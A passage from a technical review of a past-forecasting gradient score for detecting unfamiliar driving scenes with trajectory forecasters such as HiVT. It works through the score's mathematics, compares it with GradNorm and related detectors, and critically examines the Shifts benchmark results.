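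The two halves also no longer form a consistent track. On Argoverse, the car at 20 metres per second moves in steps of 0.95 metres through the first half, jumps 2 metres to the start of the second, and continues in steps of 0.62 metres. A car at constant speed appears to slow down by a third. The new decoder can learn to allow for this because the ratios are the same for every car, but the frozen encoder has to summarise slowed-down tracks that it wasn't trained on.

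This could hide some unfamiliar speeds. Suppose again that no training car exceeds 15 metres per second. On Argoverse, a car travelling at 30 would have an apparent speed of 14 in the encoder's input, within the range the encoder was trained on. But the new decoder was trained only on apparent speeds up to about 7, so the fast car might still stand out there. It is unclear which effect is stronger, and the answer may differ between models.

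The calculation covers the whole motion input on Argoverse but only part of it on Shifts, where Wiederer and colleagues also give the encoder each vehicle's velocity and acceleration and the speed limit of nearby lanes. De Vita and colleagues describe interpolation only for positions. If the velocity input kept its recorded value, the encoder would receive positions that imply a speed of 9 metres per second but a velocity of 20. De Vita and colleagues also don't say what happens to neighbouring cars. If their tracks kept their full length, a slowed-down car would move among cars at normal speed, and a neighbour's later braking could reveal part of what the model has to forecast.

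Detection can still work, since every scene is stretched in the same way. De Vita and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 71% on Shifts, which shows that useful information remains after the stretching. At least two candidate methods would preserve the true speed and might do better.

The simpler option is to leave the first half unstretched and fill the steps before it with HiVT's learned placeholders. The encoder would then receive the car's motion at its real speed, as if the car had only just come into sight.

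The other is to fill in the missing steps with plausible positions. Fan and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the earlier part of a short track from the rest and the map. When it had 10 of the 20 Argoverse positions, the best of its six estimates was on average 0.25 metres from the true earlier path. *Recover to Predict* (2026) recovers the missing history in several stages. Both methods are meant to improve forecasts. If they are used for detection, a network trained on normal driving may give an abnormal track a normal-looking beginning.

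### What a short window leaves out

Each half of an Argoverse track spans only 0.9 seconds. The halves of a Shifts track span 2.2 and 2.4 seconds, which gives a driver more time to do something informative. *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) trained four forecasters on city driving with observed pasts of 1.5 and 4.5 seconds. Finer time steps brought no clear benefit with the shorter past, and the researchers attributed this to behaviour generally changing little within 1.5 seconds. If that also holds for Argoverse, the second half of most tracks is nearly a straight continuation of the first, and the new decoder gets few examples of anything else.

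A manoeuvre that starts after the observed past can't affect the loss. Suppose a car approaches a junction at 10 metres per second and will turn the wrong way into a one-way street in a second and a half. Its observed past on Argoverse is 19 metres of ordinary straight driving, which the decoder forecasts well. The real forecast covers the next three seconds and may miss the turn.

The window moves forward with each new position, so the start of the turn soon enters the second half and can raise the loss. About a second later the turn fills the second half, and after another second it fills the first half as well. The decoder then only has to continue the turn, so the loss may fall again even though the car is now facing oncoming traffic. The loss is most sensitive to a change between the two halves. Steady wrong-way driving is easy to forecast from the first half, and only the direction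 of the lanes might lead the decoder to predict something else.

Road users who have just come into view, such as a cyclist emerging from behind a parked van, also pose a problem because they have no recorded first half from which to forecast the second. Collecting a full observed past takes two seconds on Argoverse and five on Shifts, and until then any score depends on missing positions.

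## The gradient score and what it measures

The past-forecasting loss measures how badly the new decoder predicted the second half of a track. De Vita and colleagues calculate how steeply this loss would rise or fall if certain numbers inside the decoder changed slightly. The gradient is the vector of these slopes, and its length is their anomaly score. The detector computes the gradient as a training algorithm would, but doesn't use it to change the network's weights.

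### Where in the decoder the gradient is taken

A decoder is a chain of layers. Let $h$ be the list of numbers that enters the last layer, which turns them into the positions, spreads and weights of the candidate trajectories. The score is

$$S = \lVert \nabla_h \mathcal{L}_{\text{past}} \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \left( \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}}{\partial h_i} \right)^2}$$

If $h$ contained only two numbers, with slopes of 3 and −4, the score would be 5.

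The gradient of the same loss with respect to the raw trajectory measures how moving the recorded positions would change the loss. Computing it requires backpropagating through both the new decoder and the frozen encoder, while the gradient with respect to the latent vector requires backpropagating only through the decoder. The gradient with respect to the decoder's weights measures how strongly a training step on this one scene would change the decoder. On the Shifts dataset, the gradient at the last layer separated unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones better than the alternatives that De Vita and colleagues tried.

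Their paper describes the score in more than one way. The defining equation and the overview diagram use the input of the last layer. The introduction refers to the final layer's pre-activations, which usually means the layer's output before any final nonlinear function. The abstract mentions only the "final layer", which could also mean its weights. These are different quantities. Suppose the last layer is linear, so that its output is $o = Wh + b$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $o$. Then

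$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L} = W^\top g, \qquad \nabla_o \mathcal{L} = g, \qquad \nabla_W \mathcal{L} = g\,h^\top, \qquad \lVert \nabla_W \mathcal{L} \rVert = \lVert g \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert$$

All three start from the output error $g$. The input gradient is $g$ passed back through the weights, while the length of the weight gradient is the length of $g$ times the length of $h$. A scene with large hidden features would therefore get a high weight-gradient score even if its output error were ordinary. The equation is the most explicit of the three descriptions, and the experiments probably followed it. The paper also links to a code repository, where anyone reproducing the results can check the definition.

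### The gradient of a Gaussian forecast

What the score measures depends mostly on $g$, which is easiest to work out for a single coordinate, such as a car's distance along the road. The decoder predicts a position $\mu$ with a spread $\sigma$, and the car turns out to be at $x$, an error of $d = |x - \mu|$. Without its constant term, the negative log-likelihood is

$$\ell = \log \sigma + \frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

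Networks often output $\log \sigma$ because a spread has to be positive. The two slopes are then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - x}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \log \sigma} = 1 - \frac{d^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The first slope is the error divided by the square of the spread, so halving the spread makes it four times as large. The second is zero when the error equals the predicted spread, positive but never above 1 when the spread is too wide, and negative with no limit when the spread is too narrow. The gradient can therefore be very long when the model is overconfident, but not when it is underconfident.

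The actual decoder outputs a mixture of $K$ candidates. Write $p_k$ for the probability density that candidate $k$ gives to the whole second half of the track. The responsibility of a candidate is its share of the total density at the outcome:

$$r_k = \frac{\pi_k\, p_k}{\sum_{j} \pi_j\, p_j}$$

Differentiating the mixture's loss gives the single-Gaussian slopes again, each multiplied by the candidate's responsibility. For positions on the ground plane, with $d_{k,t}$ the distance by which candidate $k$ misses at time $t$, they are

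$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mu_{k,t}} = r_k\, \frac{\mu_{k,t} - x_t}{\sigma_{k,t}^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \sigma_{k,t}} = r_k \left( 2 - \frac{d_{k,t}^2}{\sigma_{k,t}^2} \right)$$

The 2 replaces the 1 because there are two coordinates. Decoders usually compute the candidate weights $\pi_k$ from unrestricted numbers $a_k$ with the softmax function, which makes them positive and scales them to add up to one. The slope for these numbers is

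$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_k} = \pi_k - r_k$$

Suppose the decoder gives a left turn a weight of 20% and going straight on 80%, and the car turns left along the predicted path. The left-turn candidate then has a responsibility close to one. The slopes for the two weights are −0.8 and 0.8, so this part of the gradient has a length of about 1.1. It can never be longer than about 1.4, however unlikely the chosen candidate was. The score therefore stays fairly low, as it should, when a familiar driver does something unlikely but foreseen.

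The responsibilities add up to one even when no candidate is close. The least bad candidate then usually gets nearly all of the responsibility, and the gradient contains that candidate's full position error divided by its squared spread.

### Equal losses with very different scores

The following calculations use one coordinate and a last layer that passes its input on unchanged ($W$ is the identity matrix), so $h$ consists of $\mu$ and $\log \sigma$. They are not from De Vita and colleagues' paper.

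Suppose one forecast has a spread of 0.5 metres and is wrong by 1 metre. Its loss is −0.69 + 2.00 = 1.31. The slopes have sizes of 4 and 3, so the gradient has length 5.0. Another forecast has a spread of 2 metres and is wrong by 2.22 metres. Its loss is 0.69 + 0.62 = 1.31. The slopes have sizes of 0.56 and 0.23, so the gradient has length 0.6. The two forecasts have the same loss, but the gradient score is about eight times as high for the more confident one. Using $\sigma$ instead of $\log \sigma$ gives lengths of 7.2 and 0.6, so the order stays the same.

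| Forecast | Predicted spread | Error | Loss | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and wrong | 0.5 m | 1 m | 1.31 | 5.0 |
| Cautious and wrong | 2 m | 2.22 m | 1.31 | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar roundabout, very cautious | 5 m | 5 m | 2.11 | 0.2 |
| Familiar street, ordinary error | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | −0.19 | 2.0 |
| Car waiting at a red light | 0.05 m | 0.05 m | −2.50 | 20.0 |

A gradient measures steepness, not distance, so De Vita and colleagues are not quite right to explain the score as how strongly the hidden representation must change to fit the input. The confident forecast has the larger gradient, even though it would have to move only 1 metre to match the outcome and the cautious one would have to move 2.22 metres.

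A more serious problem is that the gradient score can be lower for unfamiliar scenes than for familiar ones, as the third and fourth rows of the table show. If the decoder predicts a spread of 5 metres at an unfamiliar roundabout and then misses by 5 metres, the gradient is a tenth as long as for an ordinary error on a familiar street. The loss would have ranked these two scenes correctly. The gradient score works well when the decoder stays confident in unfamiliar scenes and gets them wrong, but it can fail when the decoder responds to them, as it should, with wide forecasts.

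The waiting car scores highest, although nothing about it is unusual. Its forecast is off by 5 centimetres, which is exactly the predicted spread. A forecast with a spread of 2 metres would have to miss by about 9 metres to reach the same score. The score therefore partly reflects the decoder's confidence, whether or not the forecast is right.

There is a standard way to correct for this. Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection*, justify gradient scores with the Fisher kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are by comparing their gradients. Before comparing them, the kernel scales the gradients by the inverse of the Fisher information, which is the average squared slope to expect if the model's own probabilities are correct. For the single Gaussian, this is $1/\sigma^2$ for the position and 2 for the log-spread. Dividing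 each squared slope by its expected value gives

$$S_F = \sqrt{\frac{d^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^2}$$

which depends only on how large the error is compared with the spread. The five rows of the table would score 2.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0. The confident mistake still stands out, and the waiting car no longer does. The unfamiliar roundabout still goes unnoticed, because the decoder's caution there was justified. De Vita and colleagues' score has no such correction, although the weights of a trained last layer may change the balance.

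### What the last layer's weights do

With realistic weights, the output errors at different moments combine before the detector measures the length of the result. Errors that push a hidden number in the same direction add up, and errors that push it in opposite directions cancel.

Take the simple linear forecaster again, with the car's estimated speed as the only hidden number. The last layer multiplies this speed by 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 2.0 seconds to get the ten positions in the second half of the track. Suppose two cars both miss their forecast positions by 0.2 metres at every step. One has jittery measurements that are alternately behind and ahead of the forecast, and the other is always ahead. With a fixed spread of 1 metre, their losses are identical. The gradient with respect to the speed is

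$$\left| \sum_t t\,(\hat{x}_t - x_t) \right|$$

which is 0.1 for the jittery car and 3.1 for the car that is always ahead. A higher speed estimate would bring the forecast closer to the second car, but no speed estimate can reproduce jitter.

This may be one reason why the gradient can detect what the loss misses. The loss includes all errors, even measurement noise, but errors that the hidden features can't correct have little effect on the gradient. The effect is weaker in a real decoder, partly because it has many more hidden numbers. A real decoder also predicts the spread, whose slope depends on squared errors and doesn't cancel in this way. The gradient also doesn't help with the car at 30 metres per second in a model trained on slower traffic, because if the forecast positions are exactly right, their slopes are zero.

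A drawback of passing the error through the weights is that two decoders that produce identical forecasts can rank scenes differently. In a layer of rectified linear units, doubling one unit's output and halving the weights that lead out of it would leave every forecast the same but halve the slope for that unit. This doesn't seem to cause much trouble on Shifts, where De Vita and colleagues report stable results over repeated runs. Using the length of $g$ itself would avoid the problem but lose the cancellation of noise.

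### Earlier gradient scores for images

Researchers first developed gradient scores for images, using different losses and gradients. Kwon and colleagues used the reconstruction loss of an autoencoder and its gradient with respect to the weights. In their example, an autoencoder trained on handwritten 0s can reproduce the curves of a 5 but not its straight strokes. They argue that its weights would have to change more to reproduce the 5 accurately than to reproduce another 0. They also used the direction of the gradient, which tends to be similar across normal images and different for abnormal ones. Their method constrains these directions during training, so it can't be added to a model that has already been trained.

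The best-known method is GradNorm. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced it for trained image classifiers, which output a probability for each of $C$ classes. The correct class of a new image is unknown, so GradNorm measures the mismatch between the output and a target that gives every class the same probability. The score is the sum of the absolute values of this mismatch's derivatives with respect to the last layer's weights.

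GradNorm tends to give unfamiliar inputs lower scores, the opposite of De Vita and colleagues' method. A classifier is usually confident about a familiar image, so its output is far from uniform and the gradient tends to be larger than for an unfamiliar image. De Vita and colleagues cite GradNorm as showing that shifted inputs produce larger gradients, but its main finding is the reverse.

Huang and colleagues also tested a version closer to the trajectory score, using the classifier's own predicted class as the target. With this target, unfamiliar images did have larger gradients, because training had reduced this loss on familiar ones. But the gradient sizes of the two groups overlapped heavily, and detection was much worse than with the uniform target. Past forecasting has an advantage over both versions because its target is real data, the second half of the track.

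With the large ImageNet collection of photographs as the familiar data, GradNorm had an average AUROC of 86.3% over four sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 82.7% for the best earlier method tested. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, GradNorm wrongly accepted 54.7% of the unfamiliar ones, while the earlier method accepted 71.0%. GradNorm worked best with the last layer's weights. Its AUROC fell to 81.1% with all the weights and to 76.4% with only the first block of layers. Larger networks did not improve the results, and tripling the width of one network lowered the AUROC from 84.6% to 78.9%.

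Two studies of depth estimation are closer to the trajectory method, and all three share an author, Vasileios Belagiannis. The first is *Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2022), by Hornauer and Belagiannis. On the road, a depth model has no true depth to compare its output with. The method therefore mirrors the image, estimates depth again, mirrors the result back, and uses the difference between the two estimates as a loss. It then takes the gradient with respect to features inside the decoder rather than the weights, as De Vita and colleagues do. The second study, the image-reconstruction detector that Hornauer and colleagues published a year later, uses the reconstruction error itself rather than its gradient.

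Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis (2025), in *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation*, extended this method and compared it with a score based only on the difference between the original and mirrored estimates. They removed pixels in order from highest score to lowest and measured the depth error of the rest. A perfect score would remove the pixels with the largest errors first. On KITTI, with a version of Monodepth2 trained on single-camera video, the gap from this ideal was 0.53 for the gradient score and 2.87 for the difference score, measured as the area between the actual and ideal curves of root mean squared error.

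These results support the idea that a gradient can be more useful than its loss, but they concern errors within an image. The method rescales every gradient map to run from 0 to 1, so its scores can't show whether one image is more unfamiliar than another. For depth models that predict their own variance, Hornauer and colleagues also add a loss term that grows with this variance, so a less certain prediction contributes a larger gradient. In the trajectory score, by contrast, a wider spread usually makes the gradient smaller.

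Maag and Riedlinger (2024), in *Pixel-Wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, applied weight gradients to segmentation, which assigns a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel. An image can have about a million pixels, so a separate backward calculation for each would take far too long. The gradient of the last layer is a product of an output error and the features entering the layer, so they could compute all the scores directly from numbers the network had already produced. On LostAndFound, a dataset of small obstacles on German roads, the scores reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 69.3%.

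The score detected ordinary classification errors about as well as the highest class probability did. It was slightly better with one network (an error measure of 0.027 against 0.028, where lower is better) and slightly worse with another (0.037 against 0.033).

Training ends near a minimum of the loss, where the average gradient over the training data is close to zero. Maag and Riedlinger give a common argument for such scores based on this: familiar inputs should have small gradients. But individual gradients can be large and still average to zero, as with position slopes of 20 and −20 for cars waiting at a red light.

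### Does the gradient contain anything extra?

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, argue that the success of these methods has little to do with gradients. Their argument starts from a formula that Huang and colleagues had derived. With $h$ as the features entering the last layer and $p_j$ as the probability of class $j$, GradNorm's score is

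$$S = \frac{1}{C} \left( \sum_i |h_i| \right) \left( \sum_{j=1}^{C} |1 - C p_j| \right)$$

The first factor is the size of the features, and the second measures how far the output is from uniform. Both can be calculated once the classifier has processed the image, without computing any gradients. Huang and colleagues considered the formula a strength of GradNorm because the product of the two factors detected unfamiliar images better than either factor alone. The features alone had an average AUROC of 74.7%, and the output alone had 81.7%.

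Igoe and colleagues concluded instead that, if the product is what matters, multiplying other factors might work better. They tried several gradient-free scores, including one that used energy, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the classifier's raw outputs. They also tried a new gradient score, ExGrad, which averages the gradient's size over the classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

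| Score | Uses a gradient | Average AUROC, small images | Average AUROC, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | Yes | 90.6% | 86.4% |
| ExGrad | Yes | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| Distance of output from uniform | No | 93.5% | 81.6% |
| Feature size times energy | No | 89.6% | 87.9% |

A different gradient-free score came first in each of the two settings, beating the best gradient score by only 1.0 and 1.5 percentage points. The results show that the gradient wasn't necessary, but they don't establish that one simple score can always replace it.

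Igoe and colleagues also tested the explanation that unfamiliar inputs require larger changes to the network. If that were true, gradients from the whole network should be the most informative, because most of its layers extract features. The network could fit a single image by changing its output without learning anything about images in general, so they designed a loss that also included one familiar image from each class. The gradient of the last layer had an AUROC of 92.5%, compared with 78.7% for the gradient of the whole network. This is evidence against the explanation that Kwon and colleagues gave for autoencoders, although the experiment used classifiers.

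*GROOD* (ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues, 2023), a later method, also uses gradients. It represents each known class by the average of its feature vectors and adds one artificial point to represent unfamiliar inputs. The distances from a new image to all these points give a probability that the image is unfamiliar. The method then takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the artificial point and compares it with the gradients of the training images. An image whose gradient is far from all the training gradients gets a high score.

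On CIFAR-10, the full method had an AUROC of 93.8% for very different images and 91.2% for similar ones. Using only the distance to the artificial point gave 84.3% and 79.9%. De Vita and colleagues cite *GROOD* as showing that gradients contain more information than distances or confidence scores. But *GROOD* also proves that the length of its gradient equals the predicted probability that the image is unfamiliar, which is itself a confidence score. That probability depends on the distances to all the classes, whereas the distance-only version used just one, so the comparison doesn't answer Igoe and colleagues' objection. Using only the gradient's size (the sum of its absolute entries) gave 92.4% and 89.4%, so the gradient's direction and the comparison with training images together added between one and two points.

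In the same paper's tests, GradNorm, an older gradient score, reached only 54.9% and 57.6% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, its AUROC for very different images was 90.3% with a conventional convolutional network, but 41.8% and 35.5% with two transformers, where the score had reversed. The trajectory score uses a different loss and gradient, so these figures don't carry over directly, but its direction also often reversed on Argoverse.

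Igoe and colleagues' objection partly applies to the trajectory score. For a linear last layer, the score is the length of $W^\top g$, which can be computed without backpropagation because $W$ is fixed after training and $g$ follows from the forecast and the actual second half of the track. The gradient therefore adds no information to the forecast, the outcome and the weights. But it combines this information differently from the loss, and that matters on Shifts, where the loss alone was close to chance.

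It remains unclear which part of the combination accounts for the score's performance. De Vita and colleagues compared their score with the loss and with gradients taken elsewhere in the network, but they report no comparison with the decoder's predicted spread alone, with the error divided by the squared spread, or with a gradient corrected by the Fisher information. The predicted spread would be the most informative comparison. If narrow forecasts were more common in the unfamiliar test scenes, for example because these contained more waiting cars, the gradient score would be higher in those scenes even if the decoder made no unusual mistakes. A detector based only on the spread would then do about as well, without needing the second half of the track.

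### Running time

De Vita and colleagues measured how long the score took to compute in their driving simulator. It took about 3 milliseconds with a transformer encoder and a simple decoder, and about 4 milliseconds when both were transformers. The program that drove the car needed about 1 millisecond per step. They had not optimised their code.

At ten updates a second, 4 milliseconds is 4% of the available time. De Vita and colleagues count the remaining 96 milliseconds as free for perception and for locating the vehicle, but the forecaster and the planner also need some of that time. The gradient involves only the last layer, so it should take little of the 4 milliseconds. Most of that time probably goes into running the encoder and the new decoder. The measurements come from networks trained for the simulator, so they are only a rough guide to the running time with HiVT on real streets,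 where the encoder also has to process the map and many neighbouring cars.

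## Tests on new cities and weather

The main result for the gradient score comes from Shifts, a dataset of real driving recorded by the self-driving cars of the Russian company Yandex. The detector learns only from dry days in Moscow and then has to pick out scenes from Ann Arbor in the United States and Tel Aviv in Israel.

### How Shifts defines an unfamiliar scene

Malinin and colleagues assembled 600,000 ten-second scenes from six places. Tags give the place, season, time of day and weather of each scene, so researchers can divide the data in many ways. The standard division uses place and precipitation:

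| Part of the dataset | Places | Weather | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Moscow | Dry | 388,406 |
| Development, ID | Moscow | Dry | 27,036 |
| Development, OOD | Skolkovo, Innopolis, Modiin | Dry, rain or snow | 9,569 |
| Test, ID | Moscow | Dry | 26,865 |
| Test, OOD | Ann Arbor, Tel Aviv | Dry, rain, sleet or snow | 9,939 |

OOD scenes make up 27% of the 36,804 test scenes, and all of them come from new cities, with 6,617 from Ann Arbor and 3,322 from Tel Aviv. Wiederer et al. and De Vita et al. describe them as a mix of new cities and bad weather, but the standard split leaves out scenes from Moscow in rain or snow, so no test scene differs from the training data in weather alone.

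At least 79% of the OOD test scenes are dry, so a single AUROC for all of them can't show whether a detector responds to snow. Of the 50,000 scenes that Malinin and colleagues set aside for evaluation, 5,726 had rain, sleet or snow. Moscow accounts for 3,669 of these, which leaves at most 2,057 for the OOD test. The 3,669 unused Moscow scenes would make a cleaner test of weather, and the dataset comes with tools for splitting it again.

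The scenes are also not a representative sample of traffic. Malinin and colleagues favoured scenes in which Yandex's own forecaster had made mistakes and took more scenes from places where the fleet drove less often. The familiar test scenes are therefore probably harder than an ordinary Moscow drive, and a detector's AUROC on ordinary traffic could be higher or lower than on these scenes.

### Ensembles and confidence scores

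An ensemble is a group of models that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Its members tend to agree where the data constrain them and to diverge elsewhere. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built a driving planner on this idea. For a possible path $y$ in a scene $x$, their method measures how much the models $q_1, \dots, q_K$ disagree about the path's probability:

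$$u(y) = \operatorname{Var}_k\left[\log q_k(y \mid x)\right]$$

Malinin and colleagues adapted this planner for their baselines but changed the score. They averaged the log-probabilities across the models instead of taking the variance, averaged again over the five best paths, and reversed the sign. A high score means low confidence, which is also normal at a familiar junction. Two of the four baselines in De Vita and colleagues' comparison contain only one model, so they can't measure disagreement between models.

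| Forecaster | Score | AUROC on Shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, one model | Low confidence | 52.8% |
| Behavioural cloning, five models | Low confidence | 52.1% |
| Deep imitative model, one model | Low confidence | 51.8% |
| Deep imitative model, five models | Low confidence | 50.9% |
| HiVT* | Low confidence | 54.6% |
| HiVT* | Spread of the forecast | 50.3% |
| HiVT* | Predicted forecast error | 52.3% |
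| HiVT* | Rarity of the latent vector | 56.8% |
| HiVT* | Gradient score | 71.0% |

Behavioural cloning and the deep imitative model both predict a path one step at a time from a bird's-eye image of the scene. With either method, an ensemble of five models did slightly worse than a single model. Malinin and colleagues also tried ensembles that switch off random units, and scores that partly include disagreement between models, but none of these variants exceeded 54.5% on the test scenes.

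These figures may understate what ensembles can do. Shifts also has a weather-forecasting task, in which Malinin and colleagues used ensembles to predict air temperature and tried to detect unfamiliar climates and seasons. The ensemble's total predicted variance had an AUROC of 66.0%, while a measure of disagreement among the members' predictions reached 79.9%. The published driving comparisons include no score based purely on disagreement, so they don't test the gradient score against the kind of ensemble detector that Filos and colleagues proposed.

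### Scoring the latent vector by its density

Wiederer and colleagues took a different approach with HiVT*, their Gaussian version of HiVT. Its encoder describes each road user with a latent vector $z$ of 128 numbers. They froze the encoder, computed these vectors for the training scenes, and fitted a mixture of six Gaussians to them. The anomaly score is high where the mixture has low density:

$$q(z) = \sum_{c=1}^{6} \phi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\ m_c,\ C_c), \qquad S_{\text{density}} = -\log q(z)$$

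Each Gaussian has a weight $\phi_c$, a centre $m_c$ and a covariance matrix $C_c$, which describes its width in every direction. A car whose vector lies far from all six centres gets a high score. This mixture describes latent vectors, unlike the one HiVT* uses for its forecasts. The score requires neither a new decoder nor an actual outcome.

The latent mixture reached an AUROC of 56.8%. Wiederer and colleagues tried eight options for the number of components and chose six because it gave the highest AUROC on the development set. OOD scenes therefore influenced the design, though these came from different places than the test scenes. The researchers also trained a forecaster with its spread fixed at 1 metre. Fitting the mixture to the vectors from that forecaster's encoder raised the AUROC to 59.3%.

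The spread score in the table also helps test whether the gradient score detects new cities merely because forecasts there are narrower. The spread score is higher when HiVT* predicts a wider spread, so under this explanation its AUROC should be clearly below 50%. The AUROC is 50.3%, which is evidence against the explanation. It doesn't rule it out, because the spread score comes from the original decoder's forecast of the next five seconds, while the gradient score uses a new decoder that forecasts the past.

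### The gradient score and its ablation

De Vita and colleagues' gradient score had an AUROC of 71.0%, 14 percentage points above the latent mixture on the same encoder. The latent mixture was the main competing method, and two of the three researchers behind the gradient score, Julian Wiederer and Vasileios Belagiannis, had worked on it earlier.

They describe the familiar and unfamiliar gradients on Shifts as clearly separated, which is too strong for an AUROC of 71%. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the curves would overlap by about 70%. The improvement over the earlier scores is still large, since most of those were within five points of chance.

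De Vita and colleagues ran an ablation, changing parts of their method to find out which ones matter. They compared three tasks for the decoder: reconstructing the observed past, filling in a random half of it, and forecasting its second half. For each task, they tried the loss itself as a score, and the length of its gradient at three places in the network.

| Decoder's task | Loss | Gradient, last layer | Gradient, latent vector | Gradient, all parameters |
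|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the past | 50.0% | 50.6% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| Fill in random gaps | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% | 57.5% |
| Forecast the second half | 51.0% | 71.3% | 60.2% | 58.7% |

Neither the gradient nor the forecasting task is enough alone. Past forecasting with the plain loss gives 51.0%, and the best gradient from a reconstruction task gives 57.5%. The full method beats the best reconstruction variant by about 14 percentage points. De Vita and colleagues report a lead of over 20% against reconstruction and random masking, but they compare only last-layer gradients for that figure.

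The result also depends on where the gradient is taken. Using the latent vector instead of the last layer lowers detection performance by 11 points, even with past forecasting. This suggests that unfamiliar scenes are not mainly ones for which the encoder's summary has to change, since the gradient at the latent vector should then have been a strong signal. Combining all parameters does even worse, possibly because the full gradient's squared length is a sum over the layers, so a layer with large but uninformative gradients can dominate it. Igoe and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where the last layer alone did better than the whole network.

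### Forecasting or a different loss?

The ablation changes two things at once. The reconstruction decoders learn with a squared error, whereas the past-forecasting decoder learns with the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian mixture and also predicts a spread. This difference could explain why the last-layer gradient fails for reconstruction. With a squared error, the gradient at the decoder's output is twice the error, so its length is

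$$\lVert \nabla_{\hat{X}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{AE}} \rVert = 2\, \lVert X_{\text{past}} - \hat{X}_{\text{past}} \rVert = 2 \sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{AE}}}$$

Doubling the square root of the loss doesn't change the order of the scenes, so this gradient has exactly the same AUROC as the loss. De Vita and colleagues pass the gradient back through the last layer's weights before measuring its length. This can change the order somewhat, but the two AUROCs for reconstruction are still close, at 50.0% and 50.6%. The gradient of the past-forecasting loss can differ much more from the loss, because the two depend on the predicted spread in different ways.

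De Vita and colleagues do not report experiments with a decoder that reconstructs the past but also predicts a spread, or with one that forecasts using a squared error. These two experiments would show how much of the improvement comes from forecasting.

The past-forecasting loss is almost useless, yet its gradient reaches 71%. The loss may contain measurement noise that largely cancels in the gradient. Alternatively, the decoder may make narrower forecasts in the new cities and miss by more relative to the spread. The narrower spread would lower the loss and the larger relative miss would raise it, so the two effects could cancel in the loss but reinforce each other in the gradient.

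A calculation with one coordinate and a last layer that passes its input on unchanged illustrates this. Suppose a forecast in Moscow has a spread of 50 centimetres and an error of 50 centimetres, and a forecast in Tel Aviv has a spread of 25 centimetres and an error of 39. The losses are nearly equal, at −0.19 and −0.17, but the gradients have lengths of 2.0 and 6.4. The Tel Aviv forecast therefore gets a much higher anomaly score, even though its error is smaller. Publishing the new decoder's spreads and errors separately for familiar and unfamiliar scenes would show whether this happens on Shifts.

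### How firm the 71% is

De Vita and colleagues give the same result as 71.0% in the main comparison, 71.3% in the ablation and 70.9% in a figure. They describe the Shifts results as statistically stable over repeated runs, but don't report error bars or the number of runs. If the scenes were all independent, the standard error of an AUROC near 71% would be about 0.3 percentage points with this many scenes. Scenes from the same drive aren't independent, so the true standard error is probably larger, but hardly large enough to explain a 14-point lead.

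They also don't say whether they used the development set to pick the last layer. Choosing the best of 12 combinations on the test scenes would slightly inflate its score, but that alone can't plausibly explain an 11-point lead over the runner-up.

The small number of cities is a more serious limit. Thousands of scenes can give a precise estimate of the AUROC for Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv but still provide little evidence about a third city. De Vita and colleagues don't report results for the two cities separately, so one might be easy to detect and the other close to chance. No independent replication of the Shifts result appears to have been published.

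### Detecting a place or detecting trouble

The OOD labels depend on where a scene took place, not on whether the forecast failed. Forecasts are worse on average in the shifted scenes. The minimum average displacement error of the single behavioural-cloning model rises from 0.829 metres on familiar test scenes to 1.084 metres on shifted ones, or 31%. For HiVT*, whose encoder the gradient score uses, it rises from 0.394 to 0.473 metres, or 20%, so many forecasts on shifted scenes could still be good.

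Wiederer and colleagues' results show how different detecting unfamiliar scenes is from finding inaccurate forecasts. They removed forecasts step by step, starting with the most suspicious, and plotted the average error of those that remained. A smaller area under this curve is better. Removing forecasts in random order gives an area of 0.536, and a perfect order gives 0.190. The latent mixture, their best detector of new cities, scored 0.440. A small network that predicts the forecast error scored 0.232, although its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar scenes was only 52.3%. De Vita and colleagues report no such test for the gradient score.

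The label also applies to a whole scene, while the scores describe individual road users. In the evaluation scenes, Malinin and colleagues' tags mark about 434,000 vehicles as stationary and 414,000 as moving forward. A parked car in Tel Aviv behaves like a parked car in Moscow, but it counts as OOD. A detector that responded only to unusual behaviour would therefore have an AUROC well below 100%, and one with a high AUROC would probably be responding to something else about the place.

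Local road design is an obvious candidate. The encoder receives lanes and their speed limits, and a limit of 35 miles an hour in Ann Arbor converts to 56 kilometres an hour, which doesn't appear on Moscow's road signs. If the map stores such values exactly, a network could respond to them regardless of the traffic. The latent mixture's modest result suggests that any such clue isn't prominent in the encoder's vector, but the decoder might still amplify it.

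Tracking noise is another possible explanation. When the model predicts a small spread, as it should for a parked car, an extra centimetre of jitter in the tracked position can make the gradient much larger. Sensors that worked slightly differently in one city could therefore raise the scores there. Malinin and colleagues removed scenes with system failures or physically impossible motion, which eliminates gross errors but not small differences in jitter.

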